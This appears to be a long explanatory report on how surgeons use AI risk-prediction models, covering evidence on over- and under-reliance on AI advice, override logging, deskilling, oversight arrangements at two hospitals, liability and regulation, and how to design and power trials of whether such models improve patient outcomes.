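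- The patient is unlike those in the model's data. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, give the example of a surgeon who uses a score tested on planned hernia repairs for an emergency trauma patient. The surgeon then knows that the estimate is unreliable, but may not know whether it is too high or too low.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the first kind of reason in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. People are too quick to think they have found an exception like this. Age and the size of the operation aren't exceptions, because the model almost certainly includes them. Even adjusting the prediction for the heart valve may partly count it twice, because the ACS calculator asks for the patient's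 ASA class, and a clinician who knows about the valve will probably have chosen a worse class already.

A missing fact also matters more when the estimate is close to the threshold. The table shows how much the fact would have to change a patient's odds of death to move the estimate across the 5% threshold.

| Model's estimate | Change in odds needed to cross 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5 times as high |
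| 2% | 2.6 times as high |
| 4% | 1.3 times as high |
| 10% | About half |
| 30% | About one eighth |

If the narrowed valve doubles the odds, it justifies a critical care bed for the woman with a 4% risk but not for a patient with a 0.5% risk.

A surgeon can also accept the risk estimate but reject the action it would usually lead to. The bleeding patient in the AID-SIM-2 meetings really was at high risk, but the operation would remove much of the cause of that risk. The hospital should record such cases separately, because they are not evidence that the model is inaccurate.

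### What to record

A useful log has an entry for every patient, including those where the surgeon followed the model. The surgeon records a first estimate before seeing the model's. These four entries are invented.

| Surgeon's first estimate | Model's estimate | Rule suggests | Action taken | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Ward | Critical care | Severe narrowing of a heart valve, no field for it |
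| 3% | 7% | Critical care | Ward | Kidney test was out of date; corrected estimate 3% |
| 12% | 4% | Ward | Critical care | "Looks frail" |
| 9% | 3% | Ward | Ward | Followed the model |

One patient's outcome cannot show whether an override was right. A patient with a 10% risk of death will usually survive, and her survival doesn't prove that she could have gone to the ward. The hospital has to group similar overrides and compare their outcomes with the model's predictions.

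Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict serious complications, and over two years its surgeons gave critical care beds to 300 patients whose predicted risk was below the threshold. The average predicted risk was 10% in every group.

| Reason for the override | Patients | Complications predicted | Complications observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model lacks | 100 | 10 | 24 |
| Wrong or missing input | 60 | 6 | 13 |
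| Patient unlike the model's data | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Clinical impression only | 100 | 10 | 9 |

When surgeons overrode the model and named a fact it lacked, the patients' risk was more than twice what the model had predicted. Surgeons who gave only an impression did no better than the model, so the hospital could reasonably ask them for more specific reasons in future. There were only 40 unusual patients, which is too few to draw a conclusion about that group.

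Before acting on such a table, anyone using it needs to check how many patients with the same predicted risk had complications when their surgeons did not override the model. If that figure is also 24%, the model is badly calibrated, and the surgeons who named a missing fact had not picked out patients at higher risk than the rest. They also need to consider that critical care may have prevented some complications, so the overrides based on impressions may have been better than they look.

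Entries like the fourth in the invented log can reveal over-reliance. The surgeon thought the risk was 9% but deferred to the model's prediction of 3%. If patients like this often do badly, surgeons are abandoning good judgements, and a hospital that logs only overrides would miss it.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments with wrong AI advice have tested doctors other than surgeons. They also concern diagnosis or treatment, where experts can mark answers right or wrong, so over-reliance is easier to measure than it would be for a predicted risk.

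A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the advice was wrong on only half the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot.

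Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

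*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues had cardiac surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. The surgeons then saw expert reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way, so at first they had been too ready to accept plausible but wrong reasoning. However, they were rating answers, not treating patients, and might have been more careful, or more hurried, in a clinic.

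Wrong advice does not always lead to worse decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians had to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The AI had done well on past patients overall but poorly on complex ones like these.

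| What the physicians saw | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by simply following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little less fluid, which was much more likely to be the best choice. A few wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient.

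The same physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and they were not clearly more likely to follow good advice than bad. A list of options seems to have drawn their attention away from the patient, although the researchers had expected the vaguer formats to protect doctors' independence. A surgeon may likewise find it easier to question a plain "7%, critical care" than a screen full of options.

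### Whether explanations expose errors

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an estimate helps clinicians notice when it is wrong, as developers often hope. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. People often take an explanation as a sign that the program is competent without working through it.

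*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The sources helped physicians when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong. When the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where a source did. These numbers are small and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see good or bad sources, but the gap is very wide. A surgical risk model that lists "low albumin" beside its estimate could have a similar effect,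 because the accurate albumin finding makes the estimate look sound even if the program calculated it for the wrong operation.

In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. With explainable AI, radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong rating or abandon a correct first reading. An explanation of a scan can point to a place on the image for the radiologist to check, but a surgeon can't check a list of risk factors this way.

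A warning about a particular answer may work better than an explanation of it. The researchers in Pakistan ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians and a newer chatbot. Half the physicians saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A similar safeguard for surgeons would be to run a second risk calculator and flag large disagreements between the two.

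The program could also withhold low-confidence estimates. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 American clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy, and hiding those predictions restored much of it. But when predictions were hidden, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this increase in missed treatment.

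Having clinicians decide before they see the model's prediction also seems to help. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that people who treat AI as a second opinion are less likely to follow its mistakes. This is another reason to ask surgeons for their own estimate first, although doing so adds work for every patient.

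### Why experience may not expose a bad model

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives reason to doubt that surgeons who use a model for years will learn when it is wrong. The researchers asked 105 physicians, most often general practitioners, to treat 60 fictitious patients one after another. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately.

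The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians could have discovered that the labels were false by comparing recovery rates among the patients they treated. A typical physician treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 recover, and treated about 17 of the others and saw 12 recover, which is a rate of about 70% in both groups. But 19 recoveries leave a stronger impression than 12, and the physicians had caused that difference by treating fewer patients in the second group.

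In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other.

The task was artificial, and the physicians had no particular reason to suspect the labels. Surgeons know far more about their patients, but they see outcomes weeks later and may have a few dozen similar cases in a year. Keeping a log lets them count those outcomes more reliably than they could from memory. If a high predicted risk leads them to turn patients away, they never see how those patients would have done after surgery.

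### Ignoring a good model

Using AI predictions too little can harm patients as much as relying on them too much, though hospitals worry more about over-reliance. In the Florida follow-up study, the surgeons ignored MySurgeryRisk's good estimates for blood clots as well as its useless ones for cardiovascular complications.

Researchers measure the two failures separately, by how often clinicians adopt the AI's answer when only the AI was right and how often they keep their own answer when only they were right. Ideally both rates would be 100%. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports both for dermatologists classifying images, and they are very different from the rates Chanda and colleagues reported.

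| | Physicians answering questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Dermatologists classifying images |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 110 of 171 (64%) | 139 of 1,384 (10%) |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 31 of 48 (65%) | 487 of 569 (86%) |
| Net correct answers gained from these cases | 93 | 57 |
| Net gain if they had always followed the AI | 123 | 815 |

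The dermatologists who classified images avoided most of the AI's mistakes, mainly because they rejected nearly all of its advice. But they also left 1,245 of their own mistakes uncorrected. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right in 758 more of these cases. Their caution would have helped if the AI had been less accurate.

Experts can under-use AI more than non-experts do. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for early cancer in the lower gullet. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after a correct suggestion, and more likely to drop a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

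A clinician may also believe an estimate without acting on it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists how long three patients with advanced lung cancer would live. Before the oncologists saw an algorithm's prediction, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate, and seeing it raised this by 20.9 percentage points. The share of patients they would refer to palliative care changed by less than one percentage point.

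That may not be a failure, because guidelines already recommend early palliative care for these patients. The prediction was also centred on the answer the researchers counted as correct, so the gain shows only that the oncologists moved towards the prediction. Giving oncologists a life expectancy in months helped, but telling them that a patient had a poor prognosis compared with their other patients did not.

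How much a surgeon should defer to the model depends on which is more often right when they disagree, and this will vary by outcome and by hospital. A department that logs these disagreements can check. Training that only warns surgeons about over-reliance is likely to lead more of them to act as the dermatologists did.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A surgeon who no longer forms an estimate without the model cannot tell when to override it. The best-known evidence that regular AI use weakens skill comes from a study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Experienced endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. *Co-Defining Transparency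 for Clinical AI* cites the study in warning that trainees are especially vulnerable.

The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from estimating risk. Feedback on past patients can improve surgeons' estimates, but seeing a model's prediction before thinking about the question is unlikely to.

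Surgeons' own warnings about loss of skill mostly lack experimental evidence. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* points out that an experienced surgeon can check a recommendation against years of cases, while a trainee may have nothing to check it against. A resident could become good at checking the AI's answers without learning to reach an answer independently. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well when the guidance is taken away.

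A department can run that test with little extra work by logging surgeons' first estimates, made without the model. It can then see whether a surgeon's unaided estimates become less accurate from one year to the next. It could also have trainees assess some cases without the model and then compare their assessments with a consultant's.

### A score for everyone or one trained reader

Singapore General Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston have given very different answers to the question of who should read a model's output.

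In Singapore, CARES-ML is part of the hospital's record system, and clinicians and nurses in the preoperative clinic all use it. Thai (2026) interviewed 27 of them between February and August 2025. They thought the tool was promising for ambiguous cases but saw little value in it for routine ones. They complained that nobody had made clear what to do with a given score, and many treated using the tool as a procedure to complete. Training was inconsistent, and the interface was fragmented.

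The deeper problem was that staff were unsure whose job it was to act on the score, and professional hierarchy made this worse. For example, a nurse, an anaesthetist and a surgeon could all see a high score without anyone acting on it, because the anaesthetist assumes that the surgeon knows and the surgeon assumes that the anaesthetist has dealt with it. Thai's interviewees worked at one hospital and described their own experience, so the study cannot show how often this happens.

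The Boston hospital put one surgeon in charge of reading the output of its FLEX score, a machine-learning model, for everyone else. The model uses data available weeks before surgery to predict death, readmission, length of stay and discharge to somewhere other than home. It also lists the diagnoses that contributed most to each patient's risk. A research assistant starts with the highest-risk patients, checks their records for things the model misses, such as notes on frailty, and writes a short summary. The surgeon then decides whether to refer the patient to a clinic that prepares frail older people for surgery.

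The arrangement began with four colorectal surgeons and spread after two months to the whole gastrointestinal surgery department, which has more than 30 surgeons. Between May and August 2025, the same two people screened over 2,200 planned operations. Each week they selected about ten of more than 100 patients for closer review.

| | Singapore: everyone reads the score | Boston: one trained reader |
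|---|---|---|
| Who must understand the model | Every nurse and clinician who uses it | One surgeon and an assistant |
| Who acts on a high score | Unclear to many staff | The reading surgeon |
| Knowledge of the patient | Staff may have met the patient | Mainly the records |
| If the reader makes a systematic mistake | Colleagues may notice | It affects the whole department |
| If the reader is away | Others carry on | The process may stop |

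A single reader also gets more practice. Ten reviews a week add up to about 170 over the four months. Divided among 30 surgeons, that would be fewer than six each, far too few for anyone to notice that the model overrates a certain diagnosis. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had 60 cases and still missed the pattern, so the reader also needs to keep a tally.

The main danger in Boston is to the patients the reader never reviews. With about 125 operations a week, more than nine in ten patients get no close review in the FLEX process. Their surgeons might assume that someone would have told them about a problem, much as clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment seemed to be reassured when an AI didn't flag one. The hospital could check for this by having the reader review a few randomly chosen low-risk patients each week.

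The people who run the Boston process also developed the model. They have reported how many patients they screened but have not shown that those patients did better. Even so, naming one person to act on the output solves the problem that Singapore's staff described most clearly. A hospital could combine the two approaches by having the trained reader find the patients and suggest preparation, while each patient's own surgeon writes down an estimate before hearing the model's and makes the final decision.

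### How courts and jurors see the surgeon

If a patient is harmed, the surgeon is still the person most likely to be held responsible for the decision. Hashimoto and colleagues, writing for an American society of surgeons, explain that negligence depends on what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done. A surgeon can therefore be negligent for following a flawed recommendation that a reasonably competent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts have made few rulings on AI itself, but they have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software.

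Others can share the liability:

- A developer may be liable for a badly designed or poorly tested model, or for failing to warn that it doesn't work for certain patients.
- A hospital may be liable for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to monitor it or leaving a failing one in use.

A developer's contract may disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses, so the hospital needs to read it before deciding how much to rely on the model.

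Rejecting the model's advice doesn't guarantee protection from blame either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged doctors who had used AI. When the AI recommended something other than standard care and the patient came to harm, doctors who rejected the advice were no safer from blame than those who followed it. Research on radiologists suggests that jurors look for independent judgement, which a doctor can show by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. But if a doctor overrides the AI and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer has a strong argument, and some researchers fear that this will push doctors to comply with AI they don't trust.

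A log can also help or hurt a surgeon whose decision is questioned. A first estimate with a specific reason shows that the surgeon thought about the patient, while a vague entry such as "looks frail" would be harder to defend after a bad outcome. If surgeons expect the log to be used against them, they may write down whatever agrees with the model, and the hospital will learn nothing from it. The best protection for both patient and surgeon is probably a short reason that a colleague would accept, written before the outcome is known. If the model affected the advice, the same note should record that the patient was told.

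### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for oversight between developers and hospitals. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk AI must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Hospitals that want to know why surgeons disagreed with the program still have to ask the surgeons, because the logs record what the program did.

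An arrangement with inconsistent training and unclear ownership, like the one Thai's interviewees described, would be hard to reconcile with Article 26. Boston's use of a named reader comes closer to meeting the article, provided that the patient's surgeon can also reject the output. The Act doesn't apply to either hospital's care of its own patients, since both are outside the EU.

These duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, changed the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Medical devices are in the second group (Morgan Lewis, 2026), and software that informs treatment decisions is usually a medical device under EU law. Most surgical risk models that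 count as high-risk AI will therefore have until August 2028 to comply.

The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce a prediction or recommendation. A points score whose rules people wrote by hand may fall outside it, even though surgeons use the score the same way. A hospital would do better to apply one policy to both kinds of tool.

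In the United States, the question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
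- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is a form of human oversight. It is hard to meet if the surgeon sees a percentage and nothing else.

In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA said that software giving a probability or risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption. The FDA issued a more permissive version in January 2026. Among other changes, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Whether a particular surgical calculator needs FDA review still depends on what it predicts, what data it uses and how it presents the result.

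American surgeons therefore cannot assume that the FDA has checked a risk model just because it appears on the hospital's screen. Hashimoto and colleagues want each hospital to have a committee that vets AI tools and audits them regularly, and they suggest certifying surgeons to use particular tools. They also want developers to prevent tools from being used on the wrong patients, so that a calculator for planned hernia repair would not give a figure for a trauma case. Small hospitals may not have the staff for this, so they suggest that these hospitals work with specialist societies and insurers.

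## Measuring whether using the model improves outcomes

A committee deciding whether to adopt a risk model usually sees its AUROC and calibration first. Those figures describe the predictions, but they don't show whether patients have fewer complications when surgeons use them. Studies can answer four separate questions:

| Question | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model accurate? | Predictions and outcomes | The ACS calculator in Istanbul |
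| Do clinicians estimate risk better with it? | Estimates with and without the model | Perioperative ORACLE |
| Do decisions change? | Admissions, transfers or operations with and without the model | EQUIPTT |
| Do patients do better? | Complications or deaths with and without the model | The abstract on an automated score, below |

An accurate model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In EQUIPTT, for instance, an accurate app hardly changed the rate of poor decisions.

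### How few surgical studies measure patients' outcomes

Mevik and colleagues searched for studies up to January 2025 and found 19. Eleven of them, including seven of the eight randomised trials, tested the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. In one trial of 60 patients, the warnings cut the typical time spent with low blood pressure from 33 minutes to 8, but adverse events did not differ. The largest of the seven trials, with 214 patients, found no difference even in blood pressure. The manufacturer funded most of the 11 studies.

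The other eight studies tested tools that predict complications or death, but none measured whether clinicians' use of the tool reduced complications. Three measured accuracy, and four, including the eighth randomised trial, Perioperative ORACLE, compared or collected clinicians' estimates. In the remaining study, the SURPAS pilot, providers reported that the tool changed their interaction with the patient 44.7% of the time.

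Newer reviews found much the same. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed bowel cancer research up to May 2026 in *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* and judged most surgical risk models to be at an early stage. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covered leaks after stomach cancer surgery, found no study of whether using a model changes decisions or outcomes.

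A model can become less accurate when a hospital puts it into use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital after surgery. To run it live, the researchers cut its inputs from 58 to 32. The live version had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.925 for the full version and 0.814 for the patient's ASA class alone. The study also tested whether the program worked reliably in the record system, but that is not evidence that patients benefit.

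*Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies models by how far hospitals have adopted them. It uses three levels: models tested on past data, models that run live without influencing care, and models built into care with measurable effects. The top level includes effects on workflow as well as on patients, so a model that only reduces paperwork could be placed at the same level as one that prevents deaths.

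Trials can measure outcomes when a prediction leads to a clear action. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes CONCERN, a cluster-randomised trial in which an early warning system for hospital patients reduced mortality by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%. A nurse or doctor who gets a warning can examine the patient, but a surgeon who sees a 12% risk before an operation has no equally obvious next step unless the hospital has specified one, as the Danish hospitals have.

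### AIDPRO-CRC: same care, different way of assigning it

AIDPRO-CRC tests the later version of AID-SURG. The researchers plan to enrol 1,200 Danish adults who are about to have potentially curative surgery for a first bowel cancer, and to randomly assign 600 to each of two groups. In one group, an experienced bowel surgeon judges the patient's risk unaided. In the other, the surgeon has the model's prediction of death within a year.

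The risk level determines which of four care packages, A to D, the patient receives. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, the packages are the same in both groups and already part of standard care at the participating hospitals. Patients who decline to join the trial still receive a package. Before randomisation, the team decides whether to operate and whether to give chemotherapy or radiotherapy.

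This design removes the main weaknesses of the before-and-after AID-SURG study.

| Did this differ between the groups? | AID-SURG | AIDPRO-CRC |
|---|---|---|
| How staff assigned risk | Yes | Yes |
| The care packages available | Yes | No |
| When patients had treatment | Yes | No |

If one group in AIDPRO-CRC does better by more than chance would explain, the likely reason is that surgeons chose different packages because of the model. Zealand University Hospital, which developed the model, coordinates the trial but enrols no patients, so the trial also tests the model at hospitals that did not develop it.

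The trial may still underestimate the model's effect if the same surgeons assess patients in both groups. Surgeons, unlike patients, know which group each patient is in. They may learn which kinds of patients get high risk predictions and start to judge patients assessed without the model in the same way, which would make the groups more alike than the researchers intend.

### What a trial powered for cost can show

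AIDPRO-CRC set its sample size at 1,200 patients to detect a difference in cost. With 600 patients in each group, the trial has a 93% chance (its power) of detecting a saving of $94.90 per patient if a saving of that size exists. That calculation assumes that surgeons working alone would put more patients in the high-risk groups than the model does.

The saving comes only from the cost of the packages. Suppose package C costs $950 more than package B. If using the model leads staff to assign ten in every 100 patients to B instead of C, the average saving is $95 per patient. Researchers can record that saving as soon as staff assign the packages, before any patient has surgery.

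The University of Copenhagen's estimate of 18,000 kroner (roughly $2,800) per patient is about 30 times as large, but it covers the reduced need for healthcare under the whole AID-SURG programme, including the effect of the packages.

A cheaper package is an improvement only if patients do no worse with it. The trial records complications within 90 days as a secondary outcome, and deaths are further down the list. If 19% of patients in each group had a serious complication, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out four extra serious complications per 100 patients with the cheaper package.

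The trial is also unlikely to detect a fall in complications. In the simulated team meetings, teams that could not see which group the model had assigned chose a different one for about 15% of patients. If surgeons in the trial disagree with the model that often, and 19% of those patients would have a serious complication, preventing all of these complications would lower the overall rate by less than three percentage points. The trial has 80% power only if the fall is about six points or more, so finding no difference in complications would not show that the model is useless.

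AIDPRO-CRC has two other main outcomes, both measured in clinicians. One is a survey, which the researchers will count as positive if more than half of respondents agree that the program provides relevant and actionable information. The other is whether the program makes doctors' treatment plans more consistent, although consistent plans could still be wrong. The test is a simulation in which about 30 doctors each assess at least 20 cases, some with the program and some without.

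The first patient joined on 24 October 2025. By late January 2026, four of the seven hospitals were recruiting, according to Syfrah. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcomes in February 2027 and on all outcomes a year later. To meet the first date they need about 80 patients a month, which may be difficult because three hospitals started late. They will use the results to apply for CE marking, which the program needs before it can go on the market in the European Union.

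### An automated score and fewer complications

A conference abstract from October 2025 reports that complications fell after surgeons began to see a machine-learning risk score. The program calculated the score from the hospital record and sent it to the surgeon in an alert and an inbox message, which the surgeon had to acknowledge. The researchers compared rates of severe complications (those that needed at least a further procedure) before and after the hospital introduced the score.

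| Patients | Severe complications before | Severe complications after |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, surgeon had access to the score | 58.8% | 46.0% |
| High-risk and open surgery, surgeon had access | 61.5% | 46.6% |
| Surgeon had no access | 37.2% | 39.4% |

Among high-risk patients who had open surgery, the share who had to return to the operating theatre also fell, from 17.6% to 5.5%. Deaths did not change significantly, and neither did results after minimally invasive surgery.

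The patients whose surgeons had no access to the model provide a useful comparison group, which the AID-SURG study lacked. If better nursing or new antibiotics had reduced complications throughout the hospital, these patients should have benefited too, but their complication rate rose slightly.

However, the comparison patients were much less likely to have complications in the first place. An improvement that helped only the sickest patients, such as a better intensive care unit, could have lowered the complication rate in the high-risk group and barely changed it in the others. High-risk patients whose surgeons had no access to the model would have been a fairer comparison.

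The score may also have changed which patients had open surgery. Suppose 100 patients would have open surgery and 60 of them would have a severe complication, including 18 of the 20 sickest. If surgeons respond to an alert by cancelling those 20 operations or using keyhole surgery instead, 42 of the remaining 80 patients have a severe complication. The rate after open surgery falls from 60% to 52.5%, even though none of those 80 patients is any safer.

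The fall could also be due to chance. The reported percentages and p-values are consistent with 56 of 91 patients before and 34 of 73 after, compared using a test that could detect only a fall. For those counts, the usual test for a change in either direction gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from essentially no change to a fall of 30 percentage points. There were too few patients to learn much from the finding on deaths.

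### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a model and its care packages reduce serious complications from 28% to 19%, roughly the fall in the AID-SURG study. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two complication rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

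- The top of the fraction is 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.3555.
- The bottom is 0.09² = 0.0081.
- The result is 7.85 × 0.3555 / 0.0081 = 345 patients in each group, or about 350 with a small allowance for dropouts.

Smaller effects and rarer outcomes require many more.

| Outcome | Rate without the model | Rate with the model | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious complication | 28% | 19% | 345 |
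| Serious complication, half the benefit | 28% | 23.5% | 1,480 |
| Death within 30 days | 3% | 2% | 3,820 |
| Death within 30 days, safer operation | 1% | 0.67% | 11,900 |

The model lowers the death rate by about a third in the last two rows, a similar proportion to the fall in complications in the first. Because the risk of death is small, this is a small absolute difference, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. A single hospital can therefore seldom show that a model prevents deaths, and a trial that finds no change in mortality may have been too small to detect one.

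Randomising surgeons instead of patients would stop the same surgeon from treating one patient with the model and the next without it. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, consider this kind of cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether using a model is safe. It needs more patients than a trial that randomises them individually, because patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per surgeon and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, from 345 patients in each group to about 680.

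Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, object that ordinary trials can take years, by which time developers may have replaced the model. They favour adaptive trials, whose rules allow planned changes during the trial. Their objection applies most to models that developers update often, and less to the ACS calculator, which still uses data from 2016 to 2020.

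### When prevention makes a model look wrong

Hospitals also need to monitor a model after they adopt it, but acting on its predictions changes the outcomes used to check them. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a serious complication and another 100 a 6% risk, and both figures are right. The hospital offers prehabilitation to everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, which prevents a third of their complications. Only 20 of the high-risk patients then have a complication, instead of 30, so the model appears to overpredict. Its AUROC also falls from 0.70 to 0.65 because the two groups' complication rates are now closer together.

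If the department recalibrates the model to match, its estimate for the high-risk patients drops to 20%. That is below the threshold, so future patients like them don't get prehabilitation, and the complication rate returns to 30%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large this distortion can be. Even though the model had not changed, its apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low when alerts led clinicians to treat an extra 16 percentage points of patients. The share of flagged patients who had the outcome appeared about 65% too low.

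A department can correct for this if it has a good estimate of the treatment's effect, preferably from a randomised trial. If prehabilitation prevents a third of complications, 20 complications among treated patients imply about 30 without treatment, which matches the prediction. Adding "received prehabilitation" as a model input can make matters worse, because sicker patients are more likely to receive it and the model may associate it with higher risk.

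### When a prediction makes itself come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients with a perforated bowel, 100 of them frail, and surgeons operate on all of them. Sixty of the frail patients and ten of the others die. A model trained on these outcomes correctly predicts a 60% risk of death for frail patients and 10% for the rest.

The hospital then decides that surgery is futile above a predicted risk of 50%. Surgeons stop operating on similar frail patients, and 95 in 100 of them die.

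| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse patients above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 frail patients | 60 | 95 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 10 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 70 | 105 |
| Death rate after surgery | 35% | 10% |
| Model's AUROC across all 200 patients | 0.77 | 0.93 |

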